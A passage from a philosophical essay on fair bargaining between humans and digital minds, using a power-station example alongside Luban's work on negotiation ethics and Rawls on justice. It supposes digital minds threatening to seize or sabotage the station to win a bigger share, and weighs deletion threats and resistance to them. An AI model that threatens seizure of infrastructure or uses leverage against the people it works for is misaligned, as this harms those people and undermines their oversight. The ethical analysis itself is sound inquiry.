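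At the power station, these limits would exclude seizure and sabotage, so the town would get 7 units and the digital minds 5. The digital minds could still benefit from becoming more productive. If better solar panels let them make 4 units alone instead of 2, and the joint total stayed at 12, each side would get 6. The digital minds could also have obtained 6 by threatening to seize the station, but only the solar panels would give them an acceptable reason for that share.

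Hard bargaining is more difficult to distinguish from extortion when the threatened act is legal. Luban describes research by Steven Pepe, who gave lawyers a negotiation exercise in which they learned that the other side's clients were in the country illegally. Many used the threat of deportation to get a better settlement, which Luban considers very close to extortion. A company might similarly threaten to delete a digital mind during a dispute over electricity. Even if deletion were legal, using it to win an unrelated dispute would look much like what the lawyers did.

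Some people defend hard bargaining by arguing that anyone who negotiates has accepted the risks, as a poker player does. Luban answers that many people negotiate only because they cannot afford a trial, so they have not really consented to rough treatment. The defense is even weaker when applied to a digital mind that runs on the other party's hardware and cannot leave.

Limits on how parties bargain are not enough to prevent terrible terms. Rich told no lies and was entitled to walk away, but most people would still consider the result outrageous. Luban discusses legal scholar Murray Schwartz's proposal to reject settlements that would be unconscionable under contract law. A guaranteed minimum would have a similar effect. If Rich and Poor each had to receive at least $300, power could influence only the remaining $400. For digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people with very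 different moral views could support a limit that prevents the creation of extremely bad lives.

A party also needs to be able to refuse an offer without disaster. Luban tells of a flight attendant who claimed $20,000 in back pay for racial discrimination, turned down an offer of $450 and then lost in court. The airline tried to recover its legal costs from her under a rule that encourages settlements. The US Supreme Court refused, reasoning that defendants could otherwise pressure weak plaintiffs into accepting ridiculous offers. A digital mind that faced deletion for refusing an offer would be under far greater pressure. Forbidding that penalty might protect it more than requiring the company to negotiate politely.

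### Fair terms and terms the strong will accept

Moral limits achieve little if a strong party ignores them. Another intermediate view therefore separates what is fair from what everyone will accept. Suppose a fair division at the power station gives the town 7 units and the digital minds 5, but the town offers them 6 to prevent a seizure. The town gives up the extra unit because of the digital minds' power, but that power does not entitle them to it.

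The distinction would matter if the town later installed locks that made seizure impossible. If power determined what was fair, the digital minds would then have a weaker claim than before. If power affected only what they would accept, they never had a just claim to the sixth unit, and the town could reasonably ask for it back when the agreement came up for renewal. Digital minds that cared about fairness would also have a reason to return it without being asked.

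Rawls held that it counts against a conception of justice if people living under it would not come to want to act on it. This has some merit, because principles that nobody could follow would be useless for settling disputes. But a party cannot make a principle less fair just by refusing to follow it. If humans refused to honour fair terms with digital minds, that would be a reason to build stronger institutions, not to conclude that the digital minds had deserved less.

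The main weakness of making concessions to the strong is that it penalizes restraint, as Buchanan's natural distribution also does. Digital minds that would never seize the station would get 5 units instead of 6, so developers who wanted more for their digital minds would have a reason to make them less restrained. Giving the restrained minds 6 as well would remove this incentive, but it would extend the unfair terms to everyone. Protecting the station well enough that nobody could gain by seizing it would also remove the incentive, and it would let the town return to a split of 7 and 5.
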